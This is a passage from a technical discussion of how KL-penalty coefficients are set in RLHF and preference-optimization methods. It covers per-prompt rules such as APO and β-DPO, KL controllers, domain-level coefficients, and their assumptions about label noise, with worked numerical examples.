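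Adding a constant to every reward then changes the optimal policy too. Suppose a correct response has a reward of 2 and a wrong one has a reward of 1, where both rewards include one point for formatting, and the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the correct response 82% of the time, compared with 73% in standard RLHF. If we remove the format point, the rewards become 1 and 0 and the maximum is 1, so the wrong response has no penalty and the optimal policy never gives it. In standard RLHF, the policy would still give the correct response 73% of the time.

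Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, come closer to a prompt-level coefficient. They also start from GRPO, and measure a prompt's difficulty d as the fraction of its sampled responses that are wrong. On correct responses, they multiply β by

1 − exp( e(d − 1) ), where e ≈ 2.718,

and on wrong responses they leave it alone. The multiplier is 0.74 if half of a group of eight responses are wrong and 0.29 if seven are. GRPO's own normalization already lowers the coefficient on hard prompts, so together they give 0.37β and 0.10β. Because only correct responses have the weaker penalty, the closed form does not apply here either.

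APO relaxes the penalty selectively because of an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to reason faster but did worse on general benchmarks. With APO, its score rose from 57.8 to 66.2 on MathVista, a reasoning benchmark, and from 54.1 to 61.3 on MMStar, a general one. These gains are for the full method, which also penalizes long wrong answers.

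### Controllers for the average divergence

Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusts one β for all prompts. It clips the relative error, (KL − target)/target, to between −0.2 and 0.2 and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the clipped error, so each update changes β by at most 2%.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, adjusted the KL coefficient with a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. They wanted to compare Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters fairly, and a fixed coefficient produces a different divergence at each size. They set a target average divergence of 0.15 and a minimum coefficient of 0.05.

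If a controller keeps the average KL divergence of the narrow and wide prompts at 0.15 nats, β settles at about 2.2, and the wide prompt accounts for 98% of the divergence because of its larger reward spread. The controller also makes each prompt's divergence depend on the other prompt's rewards. If the wide prompt's reward gap doubles to 8, β rises to about 4.3, and the narrow prompt's divergence falls to a quarter of what it was, even though its own rewards haven't changed.

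Controllers are now less common, and Lambert notes that the TRL library has deleted its own. Some recent work still allows for one. For example, *ARES* (2025), a method for multimodal reasoning, keeps the KL term out of the reward partly so that a controller can track a KL budget.

### Coefficients for whole domains

Developers can also set β by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's open model, reports that in practice different domains benefit from different KL strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. The model's GRPO variant subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the reward spread does not rescale the chosen coefficients.

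A prompt's domain is known before training and does not depend on the response, so the closed form still holds if each domain has its own KL coefficient, with β(x) equal to the coefficient for x's domain. Separate coefficients could correct for reward sources with different units, such as the safety and helpfulness models that Llama 2 normalized together. They could also reflect how reliable each source is, since Lambert notes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. But prompts within a domain would still have different effective coefficients if their reward spreads differed.

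### What each direction assumes about noise

The rules based on reward gaps make opposite assumptions about which pairs are noisy. β-DPO is right to tighten the penalty on large gaps if those gaps mostly reflect outliers or differences too obvious for the policy to learn from. Adaptive preference scaling assumes that large gaps are real and that ambiguous pairs are mostly noise. ε-DPO makes a similar assumption if training runs long enough for the closed-form solution to matter. If the early gradient matters more, ε-DPO instead assumes that the labels on confusing pairs are worth learning from.

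The three test prompts from earlier show the consequences. Treating each gap as if it came from agreement among raters, and using the settings above with β and β₀ equal to 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response this often:

| Prompt | Gap | One β | β-DPO's per-pair rule | Adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 4 | 98% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| Chest pain | 0.5 | 62% | 67% | 51% |
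| Reward error | 4 | 98% | 88% | over 99.99% |

Both rules treat the harmless formatting preference and the reward model's mistake identically, as any rule must if the gap is its only signal.

One of Wu and colleagues' results conflicts with their rule. β-DPO lowers the coefficient for batches with small gaps, which relaxes the penalty. But the best of several filters they tested removed the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which they describe as especially prone to reversed labels.

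Adaptive scaling agrees better with that result, but noise alone can hardly justify adjustments as large as those in the example. Under the reliability rule, a coefficient 50 times as high on ambiguous pairs would be right only if true differences made up at most 2% of the reward variance on those pairs. The rest of the adjustment has to be justified by a belief that clear preferences matter more than their log-odds indicate.

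Automatic checks reduce the noise without removing it. GuirlVG's factor makes the KL penalty strongest for correct locations, the responses least likely to be mistakes. Among correct answers, APO applies the weakest KL penalty to those on hard prompts, where the largest share are lucky guesses. If a model can solve a four-option question 5% of the time and otherwise guesses, 83% of its correct answers are guesses. If it can solve the question 80% of the time, only 6% are.

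Developers could test whether any of these signals helps by randomly shuffling the coefficients a method assigns among the pairs in each batch. This would preserve the average β and its drift over training, so any loss in performance would come from breaking the link between each coefficient and its pair.
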